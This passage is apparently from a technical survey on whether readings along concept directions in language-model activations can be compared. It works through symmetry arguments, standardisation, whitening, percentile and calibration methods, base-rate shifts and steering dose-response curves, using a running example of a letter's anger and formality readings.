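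The tenfold stretch is therefore no objection to comparing 8 with 5 in the residual stream of these models. But the fact that a rotation preserves their ratio is weak support for the comparison. A rotation also preserves the ratio of readings along two random directions, and nobody would use that ratio to compare the strengths of two concepts. There is still a simpler argument for the second view, which is that directions of length one need not have equal units.

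### Exceptions by architecture and location

The answer can change within a single step of the computation, for example if researchers read the activation after the learned gains instead of before the normalisation. Li and Shen show that a gain can be merged into the matrix that follows it. One can also multiply a gain by ten and divide the matching weights by ten, which leaves the output unchanged. The tenfold stretch is therefore possible again at this point, and the full symmetry argument applies to a raw ranking of anger and formality. The causal inner product addresses a similar freedom at the last layer.

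LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the model's output. Subtracting the mean also makes it irrelevant to later layers, so Li and Shen's conversion to RMSNorm can remove it from the stream without altering the output. Removing it can change the reading along any direction whose entries don't sum to zero, by different amounts for different directions. Subtracting the mean of each direction's entries from those entries avoids the problem.

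Attention allows a much wider range of changes. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and the dot product of a query with a key determines how much one token draws on another. Yao and colleagues note that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and compensating in the keys leaves all these dot products the same. Many models also rotate pairs of entries in the queries and keys to encode each token's position. This scheme, called RoPE, restricts which matrices work, but each pair can still have its own scale factor, so lengths, cosines and ratios of readings can all change. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives the full set of changes allowed under RoPE, which still includes any invertible change to the values.

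This affects methods that measure similarity in these spaces. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding some stored keys, chosen by the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues point out that it can discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They suggest measuring how much the attention scores would change on average if one key replaced another, a quantity that is the same in both models.

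Many transformers also have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of hidden values. Li and Shen show that each channel in one of these sets can be rescaled separately and the change undone by adjusting the next matrix. Comparing the sizes of two channels in that set is therefore difficult for the same reason as comparing two ReLU units.

A model's particular weights may create further exceptions. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a ReLU unit that never activates, so its outgoing weights can take any values. The general rules for an architecture do not cover such cases.

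### If there is only one trained model

An engineer who monitors one deployed model might object that the rewritten versions don't exist, because training produced one set of weights, and with those weights the readings are 8 and 5. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that a number which varies among equivalent sets of weights describes only one set and the procedure that produced it. Researchers need to show that the number is stable across random seeds and training runs before claiming anything more general, and they rarely do.

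This answer allows a monitor on a fixed model, which needs no claim about other models. But if the developer retrains the model, the old comparisons may not hold. Rotations preserve the ratio, but separate training runs generally produce different functions, not just the same function in new coordinates.

One experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that the allowed changes account for part of the difference between separately trained networks. They joined the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another that started from different random weights. To connect the two, they only reordered the ReLU units and rescaled each one separately. At most of the layers tested, accuracy fell by less than about 10%. The result doesn't show how much of the difference was due to rescaling and how much to reordering. A more flexible linear connection also worked better.

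Lee and Kondor argue that choosing one checkpoint doesn't make its coordinates intrinsic to the information it represents. They consider two models, possibly with different architectures, that give the same output scores for every input. If both end in a linear layer and meet some standard conditions, an invertible affine map relates their final activations. That map can include a stretch, even if neither architecture would allow one within its own weights.

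Whether two directions can be compared therefore depends on the scope of the claim. It can be true that the anger reading is larger than the formality reading in this particular model. But a claim that any model with the same behavior represents more anger than formality here must hold under every affine map, at least at the final layer.

### Ordering texts by dose

Comparing texts along one direction avoids having to match two units. Experiments also directly support such comparisons, although they can only show that readings rise with something else we can vary.

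Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one example, the number was the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell as the dose became life-threatening. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the doses ranged from 500 to 16,000 mg.

The fixed wording keeps most of the remainder the same from prompt to prompt, and a high offset on "afraid" could not make the curve rise. But the experiment doesn't give "afraid" an interval scale, because nobody knows whether going from 4,000 to 8,000 mg should add as much fear as going from 8,000 to 12,000 mg.

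The result seems to hold in smaller models too. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the study on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and reports that readings again changed with the numbers in the prompts. An accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, describes the test, which used six templates and four emotions and checked whether each Spearman correlation between number and reading had the expected sign. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rank orders agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Checking only the sign is lenient, since a correlation as weak as 0.1 would pass.

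*From Stories to Features* (2026) varies doses of Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup. As a control, it separately varies a number of steps, in case the readings respond to any growing number. It uses nine Tylenol doses from 1,000 to 9,000 mg and 14 ibuprofen doses from 100 to 19,200 mg. The study scores each vector by the average rise in its reading across the three drugs minus the rise for steps, and displays the top two vectors in each of three models. The readings on all of these vectors rise with the dose, partly because the study selected the vectors for that. This shows that such directions exist, but not that readings on an "afraid" direction chosen beforehand would rise.

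### Ordering texts by amount

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (August 2026), Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand varied the amount of a concept more directly, using sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records. They built paragraphs of n sentences, k of which were about the chosen topic, and correlated each paragraph's score with k. They tested all three topics on four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For each method and each of the 12 combinations of topic and model, they scored 330 paragraphs of ten sentences.

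They compared three ways of scoring. The first was a probe on activations averaged over all tokens. The second was a probe on the last token, the average or the maximum, whichever had the best validation accuracy. The third used five concept directions from the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that trains a non-linear predictor and extracts the directions that most affect its predictions. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the 12 combinations. "Mixed" leaves out paragraphs that are entirely on or off the topic.

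| Method | 10 sentences | 10 sentences, mixed | 5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, averaged activations | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Probe, most accurate summary | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Five concept directions | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.83 |

The averaged probe orders paragraphs well, but the test favours it. If a sentence's activations didn't depend on its neighbours, each added on-topic sentence would move the average towards the on-topic side, so a linear score would rise with k almost automatically. The other methods have a harder task, and the lowest figure is 0.15, so even comparisons along a fixed direction can be unreliable.

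The test also measures how much of a paragraph is about a topic, which is different from how intensely a sentence expresses it. A letter with five mildly annoyed sentences might get a higher anger reading than one with a single furious sentence. Hazenoot and colleagues had only yes-or-no labels for their sentences and left testing against human ratings of degree to future work.

Their method also puts each sentence inside a fixed prompt, such as a question about whether the sentence concerns the environment. In tests of seven versions of the prompt on the governance topic, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 percentage points for the concept directions and by 3 to 5 for a last-token probe. Readings along one direction are therefore safest to compare when the texts are placed in the same prompt.

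The study also gives an example of directions with different zeros. For display, Hazenoot and colleagues rescaled the scores from the five concept directions to run from −1 to 1 within each topic. For the largest model, the threshold for counting a sentence as on-topic was then 0.191 for environmental content, 0.397 for social content and 0.385 for governance. A sentence scoring 0.3 on each would count as on-topic for the environment but off-topic for the other two.

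## The view that readings compare once each is standardised

We can still compare readings from directions with different zeros and units if we first restate each reading relative to what is usual for its direction. Researchers define what is usual by choosing a set of texts, called the reference text, which supplies the zero and the unit. The methods below range from the simplest, which only moves the zero, to one that uses the whole pattern of variation in the activations.

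### Centring and standardising

Centring subtracts a direction's average reading on the reference text, μ. If h̄ is the average activation on that text, then

p − μ = v̂ · (h − h̄)

so subtracting h̄ from every activation centres all the directions at once. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), for example, estimates h̄ from 100 baseline words. Yao and colleagues point out that a shift of the coordinates that would change ordinary cosines leaves the cosines of centred activations alone. The effect of centring can be drastic: in one of Hollowell's Gemma models, centring turned near-perfect agreement between the emotion profiles of the base and tuned versions into none.

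Centring does not change the units. It also assumes that the average level of a concept in the reference text is a sensible zero. For example, after centring on complaint letters, an anger reading of zero means as much anger as in a typical complaint.

A standardised reading also divides by the standard deviation of the readings on the reference text, σ:

z = (p − μ) / σ

Suppose the reference text is a collection of online comments, on which anger readings average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and formality readings average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The letter's anger reading of 8 becomes (8 − 7)/2 = 0.5, and its formality reading of 5 becomes (5 − 1)/1 = 4. Standardising therefore puts formality well above anger, reversing the order of the raw readings.

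*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare a model's activations under two instructions. It calculates the average and standard deviation once, from a set of reference prompts, and uses the same values for both instructions, so any change in the standardised reading must come from the activation.

Standardising answers the symmetry argument against ranking anger and formality, at least for probes. After a stretch, the matching probe gives every text the same score as before, so the average and standard deviation don't change either. Resetting the probe to length one multiplies both the standard deviation and each score's distance from the average by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. Standardising doesn't answer the argument for difference-in-means directions, because a stretch can change the order of the texts'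 scores.

Researchers also standardise the individual entries of activations, which is different from standardising readings. For the main comparison of directions, Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, because using each model's own would put the two models' directions in slightly different coordinate systems. *Don't Ask* divides each entry of a difference in means by that entry's variance. Without this step, the separation between a concept's two poles collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers. Neither operation ensures that two finished concept directions have equal spread on a reference text.

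### Percentiles

A reading's percentile is the share of reference texts with a lower reading. Percentiles need only an ordinal scale, because they stay the same under any change to a direction's scale that preserves the order of the readings, including uneven stretching.

If the readings on online comments follow a normal distribution, the letter is at about the 69th percentile for anger, and only about one comment in 32,000 would have a higher formality reading. If the distribution is not normal, a reading four standard deviations above the average can be much less unusual. As many as one text in 17, but no more, could have a reading at least that high. Two concepts with the same standardised reading can therefore have very different percentiles.

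Percentiles distinguish extreme readings poorly, because every reading above the highest in the reference texts gets the same percentile, however far above it is. With 1,000 reference texts, we cannot distinguish a reading that one text in 10,000 would exceed from one that only one in a million would.

### Whitening

Standardising uses only the spread along each direction. Whitening, the step behind the causal inner product, also takes account of how readings along different directions vary together. Here it applies to activations rather than output vectors. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the reference text, the whitened activation is

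Σ^(−1/2)(h − h̄)

The length of a whitened activation is its Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((h − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − h̄))

This formula doesn't contain a concept direction. It measures how unusual the activation is overall, and a text can have a large D without being angry or formal. To get a reading for one concept, we whiten its difference in means v as well and project onto the result:

r = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄) / √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

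Suppose a toy network's activation has only two entries, one for anger and one for formality, and the two readings have a correlation of −0.5 across the online comments because formal comments tend to be calm. The letter's standardised readings of 0.5 and 4 then become whitened readings of about 2.9 and 4.9. Its anger is ordinary for an online comment but high for a comment this formal. Here, standardising makes the first comparison and whitening makes the second.

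Whitened readings along a difference in means stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates, as standardised probe scores do. But whitening changes the direction as well as the unit, since the formula projects onto Σ⁻¹v rather than v. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines the same correction using the within-class covariance matrix. The corrected and original directions are the same only if the difference in means is an eigenvector of that matrix, meaning that the matrix scales it without turning it. A ranking may therefore change after whitening because the readings are taken along different directions.

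The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 entries, it contains about 8.4 million separate numbers. To calculate whitened cosines between directions, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates the matrix from 600 prompts at each layer and adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry so that it has a stable inverse. But 600 activations can vary around their average along at most 599 directions. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the added constant alone would set the estimated variance along all the others. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) instead keeps only the 256 of 768 directions with the most variance, which account for 99.7% of the total. This avoids dividing by tiny variances, but it discards any concept stored in the other 512 directions.

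Those low-variance directions matter because whitening magnifies them. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) studied 5,000 images and their captions, using several models that turn them into vectors. For the images in one version of the CLIP model, the 95 directions with the most variance accounted for 66% of the average squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards. The many directions with little variance then dominated the Mahalanobis distance. The distance still picked out atypical images well, but an alarm based on it would respond mainly to directions the model hardly uses for ordinary inputs.

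### A question with a checkable answer

The best argument for standardising is that it lets us ask a clear question, whether a reading is unusually high for its concept, and check the answer without anyone rating how angry a text is. If a reading is at the 99th percentile, about 1% of new texts from the same source should exceed it, and we can test this by setting some reference texts aside and counting. Percentiles also have the same meaning for every concept, since readings at the 99th percentile for anger and for formality are equally rare on the reference text, whatever the lengths and offsets of the two directions.

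Ahnouch and Elaachak ran this kind of check on Mahalanobis distances. They set a threshold that would cut off 1% of images if the vectors followed a normal distribution, but it cut off 31%. A threshold set from the measured distribution of distances cut off 1.0%. The distances did not match the prediction even though the individual whitened coordinates had looked close to normal. Anyone who converts standard deviations into probabilities without looking at the actual readings could make the same error. Using percentiles from fresh reference texts avoids it.

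Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, makes a similar case for single neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. One neuron's output may usually vary by tenths and another's by tens, so a raw rise of 0.5 can be large for the first and negligible for the second. Wilam subtracts each neuron's average output on ordinary code and divides by its standard deviation on the same code. To find the neurons that respond to a Python construct such as a "for" loop, Wilam compares prompts containing the construct with prompts in which the same word is used differently, for example in a comment. Wilam then repeats the measurement with newly drawn prompts to see how much the result varies by chance.

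### Changing the reference text

The obvious objection to standardising is that the result depends on which texts we choose. Suppose we replace the online comments with complaint letters. Anger readings on the letters average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and formality readings average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The table also includes the ordinary text from the earlier comparison of measures.

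| Reference text | Anger: average, SD | Formality: average, SD | Letter's anger | Letter's formality | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 6, 2 | 1, 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Formality |
| Online comments | 7, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Formality |
| Complaint letters | 7.5, 0.5 | 6, 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Anger |

The letter is very formal for an online comment and rather informal for a complaint. Both statements are true, and they are compatible because they compare the letter with different kinds of text. The statement that the letter is more formal than angry doesn't specify what kind of text to compare it with, so standardising the readings cannot settle whether it is true.

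Wilam's results show that even finer choices matter. The method calculates a separate average and standard deviation for each of 20 kinds of position, which combine the type of token with how far into the prompt it comes. With coarser groupings, each construct's list of the 5% of neurons that respond most typically shared between 73% and 87% of its neurons with the original list, depending on the grouping. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, again depending on the grouping, this change altered the list more than a new draw of prompts did.

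OpenCoder's training data isn't public, so Wilam's ordinary code comes from a public collection of Python files. Nobody has measured how much this substitution affects the readings. Reference texts can also be missing. Sofroniew and colleagues published the prompt that generated their neutral dialogues but not the dialogues, so *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) had to generate 500 new ones. In that work the dialogues were used to clean up the emotion vectors, but a standardised reading can't be reproduced without its reference texts either.

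Defenders of this view can reply that the purpose determines the right reference text. For example, a company that wants to find unusually angry customer emails should use its own customer emails as the reference. This is sensible for a specific task, but it makes the ranking of two concepts in a text depend on the reference population as well as on the text.

### Rare concepts and common ones

Even when the reference texts are fixed, the unit of a standardised reading depends on how common the concept is in them. Suppose two concepts each have a reading of 10 when present and 0 when absent, and the same reading represents the same strength for both. If one concept is present in half the reference texts, its readings average 5 with a standard deviation of 5, so a text that contains it has a standardised reading of 1. If the other is present in 1% of the texts, its readings average 0.1 with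 a standard deviation of about 1, so a text that contains it has a standardised reading of about 9.9. The two concepts are equally strong when present, but their standardised readings differ by a factor of about ten.

Percentiles have a related problem, because two equally rare readings can differ in strength. In a collection of commercial contracts, a mildly irritated sentence might be at the 99th percentile for anger, while a sentence at the 99th percentile for formality would be extremely formal.

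The denominator can also change during training. As OpenCoder trained, the spread of its neurons' activations on ordinary code shrank. Wilam found that the overall standardised response grew for 144 of the 169 constructs, even though the raw response shrank for 148. Someone who saw only the standardised figures would conclude that the model was responding more strongly to most constructs. Wilam therefore uses raw units to measure the size of a response and standardised units to identify which neurons respond.

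One way to reduce the influence of rarity is to base the unit on texts that express the concept as strongly as possible. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn did this in *Neural Transparency* (2025) for a display that predicts a chatbot's personality from the instructions a user writes for it. Their readings along directions for eight traits, including formality, empathy and toxicity, had "substantially different scales across traits" even after they had divided out the length of each vector. They therefore asked another model to write instructions that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. They then converted positive readings to a share of the highest reading these instructions produced, and negative readings to a share of the lowest.

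A formality score of 0.5 on this display means half the highest reading the researchers could obtain, regardless of how rare formal instructions are. But that maximum depends on how well the other model wrote its examples, and shorter instructions gave more extreme readings even when they meant the same thing. The rescaling also keeps the raw zero, so any offset in the raw readings remains. The readings also followed the intended strength more closely for some traits than for others. When Karny and colleagues requested instructions at five levels of each trait, the level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variance in readings for five traits, including formality, but only 34% for hallucination.

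### When the signal is in the tail

Averages and standard deviations describe a concept's readings well if the concept raises all of them by a similar amount, but Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that it usually doesn't. They took readings on individual tokens or image patches, labelled by the concepts they belonged to. They tested CLIP and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which handle both images and text, and the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Their concept directions included averages, probes and sparse autoencoder features.

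On tokens without the concept, readings followed a roughly normal distribution centred on zero. Most tokens that belonged to the concept had readings in the same range. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens on average exceeded the 98th percentile of readings on tokens without it. But a small group had much higher readings, and most images or texts containing the concept had at least one such token. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators.

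They then tested whether the highest reading in an image or text is enough to detect a concept. The table gives results for probes on the Llama model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the true cases and flags fewer false ones. The best alternative is the highest score among methods that used the average reading, the last token, a random token or a special summary token, or that asked the model whether the concept was present.

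| Dataset | Type | Highest reading | Average reading | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Images | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | Images | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pascal | Images | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PERSUADE | Text | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| El Capitan | Text | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| GoEmotions | Text | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded. Lower thresholds caught more of these tokens but produced too many false positives. Sparse autoencoder features were an exception and performed similarly across thresholds.

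They attribute this to some attention heads that both respond to a concept and write it back into the residual stream. In a simplified model of such a head, they prove that any gap between two tokens' readings widens from one layer to the next. If the readings the head attends to are skewed towards high values, the gaps between the highest readings widen fastest.

This affects standardised readings in two ways. First, averaging over a text can hide a strong signal. If ten of a letter's 200 tokens have a standardised anger reading of 6 and the rest have a reading of 0, the average is only 0.3, the same as for a letter with a reading of 0.3 on every token. Second, if the reference text contains the concept, a few extreme tokens can inflate the standard deviation. Suppose 99% of tokens have readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% have readings of 10. The overall standard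 deviation rises to about 1.4, which lowers the standardised reading of the extreme tokens from 10 to about 7. A reference text without the concept avoids this, and because its readings are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is a reasonable unit of background noise.

If maximums are used instead of averages, longer texts tend to score higher because they have more chances of a high reading. With independent, normally distributed readings, the highest of 100 token readings is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. A letter's highest reading should therefore be compared with the highest readings of reference texts of similar length.

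The F1 scores measure how well a method detects whether a concept is present, not how strong the concept is. This may be why averages looked better in Hazenoot and colleagues' study, where the task was to order paragraphs by how many of their sentences were about a topic. The best threshold also varied between concepts, and Goldberg and colleagues could not explain why. The same percentile may therefore be stronger evidence for one concept than for another.

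### Separation as a unit

Another approach uses the whole distribution of readings with and without a concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure how well a neuron's outputs separate k concepts. If fᵢ is the distribution of outputs on texts with concept i, M is the average of the k distributions and H is entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), the score is

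S = √( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂ k )

This is a version of the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Unlike a difference between averages, it also detects differences in spread and shape.

Fereidouni and colleagues averaged the score over the neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-2B and over the features of two sparse autoencoders, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. For four news topics, the average was 0.37 for the neurons, 0.65 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.71 for the larger one. For six emotions, the averages were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45. The autoencoder features may score higher partly because any unit that is active for only one concept gets a score of 1, and sparse features are more likely to be active for only one.

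One could apply the same score to a concept direction, using texts with and without the concept. But it would rate the direction, not the letter. To interpret a single reading x, we can use another quantity from the study, the probability that the reading came from a text with the concept:

probability = f_with(x) / (f_with(x) + f_without(x))

The formula assumes that both kinds of text are equally common. Suppose all four distributions are normal. Anger readings average 6 on ordinary texts and 10 on very angry ones, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. Formality readings average 1 on ordinary texts and 11 on very formal ones, with a standard deviation of 2.5 for both. The formality direction then separates its two groups better. But the letter's anger reading of 8 gives a 50% probability that it is a very angry text, while its formality reading of 5 gives only a 17% probability that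 it is a very formal one. The letter is again more likely to be very angry than very formal, although its formality reading is higher when both readings are standardised on the same ordinary texts.

This unit requires labelled examples, and someone has to decide what counts as "very angry" and "very formal". It also stops distinguishing readings far outside the overlap between the two groups, so a furious letter and an even more furious one would both have a probability close to 100%.

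## The view that readings compare only through behaviour

On the fourth view, an anger reading of 8 and a formality reading of 5 share no scale inside the model, so we can compare them only by converting both into measures of the model's behaviour. For example, the model could continue the tenant's letter, and judges could decide whether the continuation is angry and whether it is formal.

The view has an observational version and a causal one. In the observational version, we compare how often an angry continuation follows an anger reading of about 8 with how often a formal continuation follows a formality reading of about 5. In the causal version, we add a fixed amount of the anger direction to the activation and measure how much more likely an angry continuation becomes.

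In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give the general argument for such conversions. Once measurements are on a shared scale, we can combine them without "comparing apples and oranges" and apply one rule to all of them, such as calling any body temperature above 100°F a fever.

### From readings to probabilities

A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. Of the texts with a predicted probability of 40%, about 40% should show the behaviour. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table in which 15 forecasts put the chance of rain at 40% to 49%. It rained after 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

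The most common way to convert a reading into a probability is logistic calibration, or Platt scaling, which J. C. Platt proposed in 1999 for another kind of classifier. It uses an S-shaped curve:

q = σ(a × reading + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how to fit it. For a concept direction, the steps are as follows.

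1. Take texts that played no part in finding the direction. Record each text's reading and whether the behaviour followed (y = 1) or not (y = 0).
2. Choose the a and b that make these outcomes most probable, by minimising the sum of −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)] over the texts.
3. Keep a and b fixed and apply the curve to new readings.

Each direction gets its own a and b. Suppose the fit gives 0.25 and −2.4 for anger, and 0.4 and −3.4 for formality. For the tenant's letter,

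P(anger) = σ(0.25 × 8 − 2.4) = σ(−0.4) ≈ 40%

P(formality) = σ(0.4 × 5 − 3.4) = σ(−1.4) ≈ 20%

Anger again ranks highest, but this time the units and offsets of the directions don't affect the result, because fitting a and b compensates for them. If we doubled every anger reading, the fitted a would halve and the probability would stay at 40%.

The S-shape is an assumption, though Silva Filho and colleagues note that it follows if the readings with and without the behaviour are both normally distributed with the same spread. Goldberg and colleagues found that readings often have a long upper tail on texts that contain the concept. The curve may fit badly in those cases.

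Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan applied to calibration in 2002, assumes only that the probability never falls as the reading rises. Suppose six letters have anger readings of 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and only the second, fifth and sixth have angry continuations. We start with the outcomes as probabilities: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so we replace both with their average, 0.5. The fourth value is lower than 0.5, so we average the second, third and fourth outcomes and get 1/3. The sequence no longer falls, and the fitted probabilities are 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 100% and 100%.

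With so few letters, the method gives an angry continuation a probability of 100% at a reading of 8. It also assigns equal probabilities to readings of 4 and 7, which loses their order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured this loss on the confidence levels that language models state in words. Platt scaling kept every distinct level in all 22 combinations of model and task, while isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

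### Calibration error and ranking

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). We sort the predictions into bins by probability and compare each bin's average probability with the share of cases in which the behaviour occurred. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed share − average probability|

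Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases.

| Cases in bin | Average probability | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 0.19. The result depends on the number of bins, and a low value doesn't mean that the predictions are informative. If 10% of letters have angry continuations, a forecaster who gives every letter a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports this problem with language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Four calibration methods brought the ECE of almost every confidence score close to zero, including the least informative ones.

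Researchers usually report how informative a probe is by its AUROC, the chance that a random text with the behaviour has a higher reading than a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so if a calibrated probe gives three letters probabilities of 20%, 40% and 80%, halving all three leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes every probability too low. Two probes can therefore both rank texts well while one gives probabilities that are much too high and the other much too low. Comparing their outputs on a single text would then be misleading.

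Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found a large gap between probes' ranking performance and their calibration. They trained probes on four language models to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones, using textbook-style questions. They tested the probes on the same style and on versions rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes and casual messages. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook style and about 0.1 lower on the others. But across the 16 combinations of model and style, the probes' raw probabilities had an average ECE of 0.341, when researchers usually want less than 0.05. Platt scaling reduced the average to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations remained above 0.05. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, and Mishra and colleagues suspect that it overfitted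 the small calibration sets.

Guo and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence can arise in neural networks because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples could easily do the same. Calibrating a probe afterwards doesn't have to make it less useful. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), which estimates a model's confidence from its activations, found that Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a third method all reduced calibration error without lowering the paper's measure of usefulness.

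### When angry text becomes rare

A calibrated probability is valid only for the mix of texts used to fit it. Suppose angry text made up 10% of the traffic when we fitted the anger curve, and its share then falls to 1%. If angry texts still have the same range of readings as before, and so do the others, only b needs to change. We add the new log-odds of angry text and subtract the old:

new b = −2.4 + log(0.01/0.99) − log(0.10/0.90) ≈ −4.8

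P(anger) = σ(0.25 × 8 − 4.8) = σ(−2.8) ≈ 6%

The probability of a formal continuation is still 20%, so formality now ranks higher. The order reverses once angry text makes up less than about 4% of the traffic, even though the letter, the model and both readings have not changed.

The correction is simple but requires knowing the new base rate. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) recalibrated a detector on 10 examples with an imposter and 10 without, then tested it with one imposter for every 75 honest cases. A probability of 50% in the first setting corresponds to about 1.3% in the second. The study describes the correction but reports uncorrected results, because corrected ones would depend on an assumed base rate. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead estimates the correction from a small labelled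 sample. It shifts all the log-odds by one constant so that the average probability matches the share of positive cases in the sample.

Ignoring base rates can cause very large errors. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used one detector to find economic announcements from movements in stock futures prices. If π is the share of real announcements among the times searched, T the share of these that the detector flags, and F the share of other times that it flags, then

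share of detections that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In two sets of times where most candidates were real, 100% and 91% of the detections were correct. In a third set, where only 10.5% of the candidates were real, 18.3% of the detections were correct, far below the 95.5% average of the first two. The formula predicted 17.7%, but it used the detector's T for the third set, about 66%, compared with 90% for the first. In practice, other things often change along with the base rate. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues lost 0.21 of AUROC on questions from a different exam, and changing b cannot fix a worse ranking.

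A defender of the observational version can remove the base rate from the comparison by looking at how much each reading changes the odds. If 10% of traffic is angry text, the odds of an angry continuation are 1 to 9 before we see the reading, and the anger reading of 8 multiplies them by about 6. The multiplier is about the same if only 1% of traffic is angry. If 20% of texts have formal continuations, a formality reading of 5 leaves the odds of a formal continuation almost unchanged. The anger reading is therefore stronger evidence at either base rate. However, a reading can be strong evidence because the direction detects its concept accurately, even if the text contains little of that concept.

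### The dose-response slope

Calibration also doesn't show that the anger in an activation causes angry writing. For example, insults in the letter could raise the reading and separately lead the model to write an angry continuation. The causal version tests this by steering the model by different amounts and measuring the change in behaviour.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave models questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as flattery. They measured behaviour as m, the log-odds of choosing that answer over the other. They added a steering vector at seven multiples λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average m at each multiple. The slope of the line is

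slope = Σ (λ − λ̄)(m − m̄) / Σ (λ − λ̄)²

where the bars mark averages. A slope of 0.5 means that adding one more copy of the vector raises the log-odds by 0.5, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope but also reports the share of inputs on which steering lowers m, which an average can hide.

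A straight line fits only part of the dose-response curve. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified language model that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the dose rises. Their tests on real models also gave mostly S-shaped curves, although strong steering sometimes reduced the output to punctuation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the effect rises, peaks and then falls as stronger steering damages the model's predictions. Measuring behaviour in log-odds removes the flattening near 0% and 100%, but not this decline at high doses.

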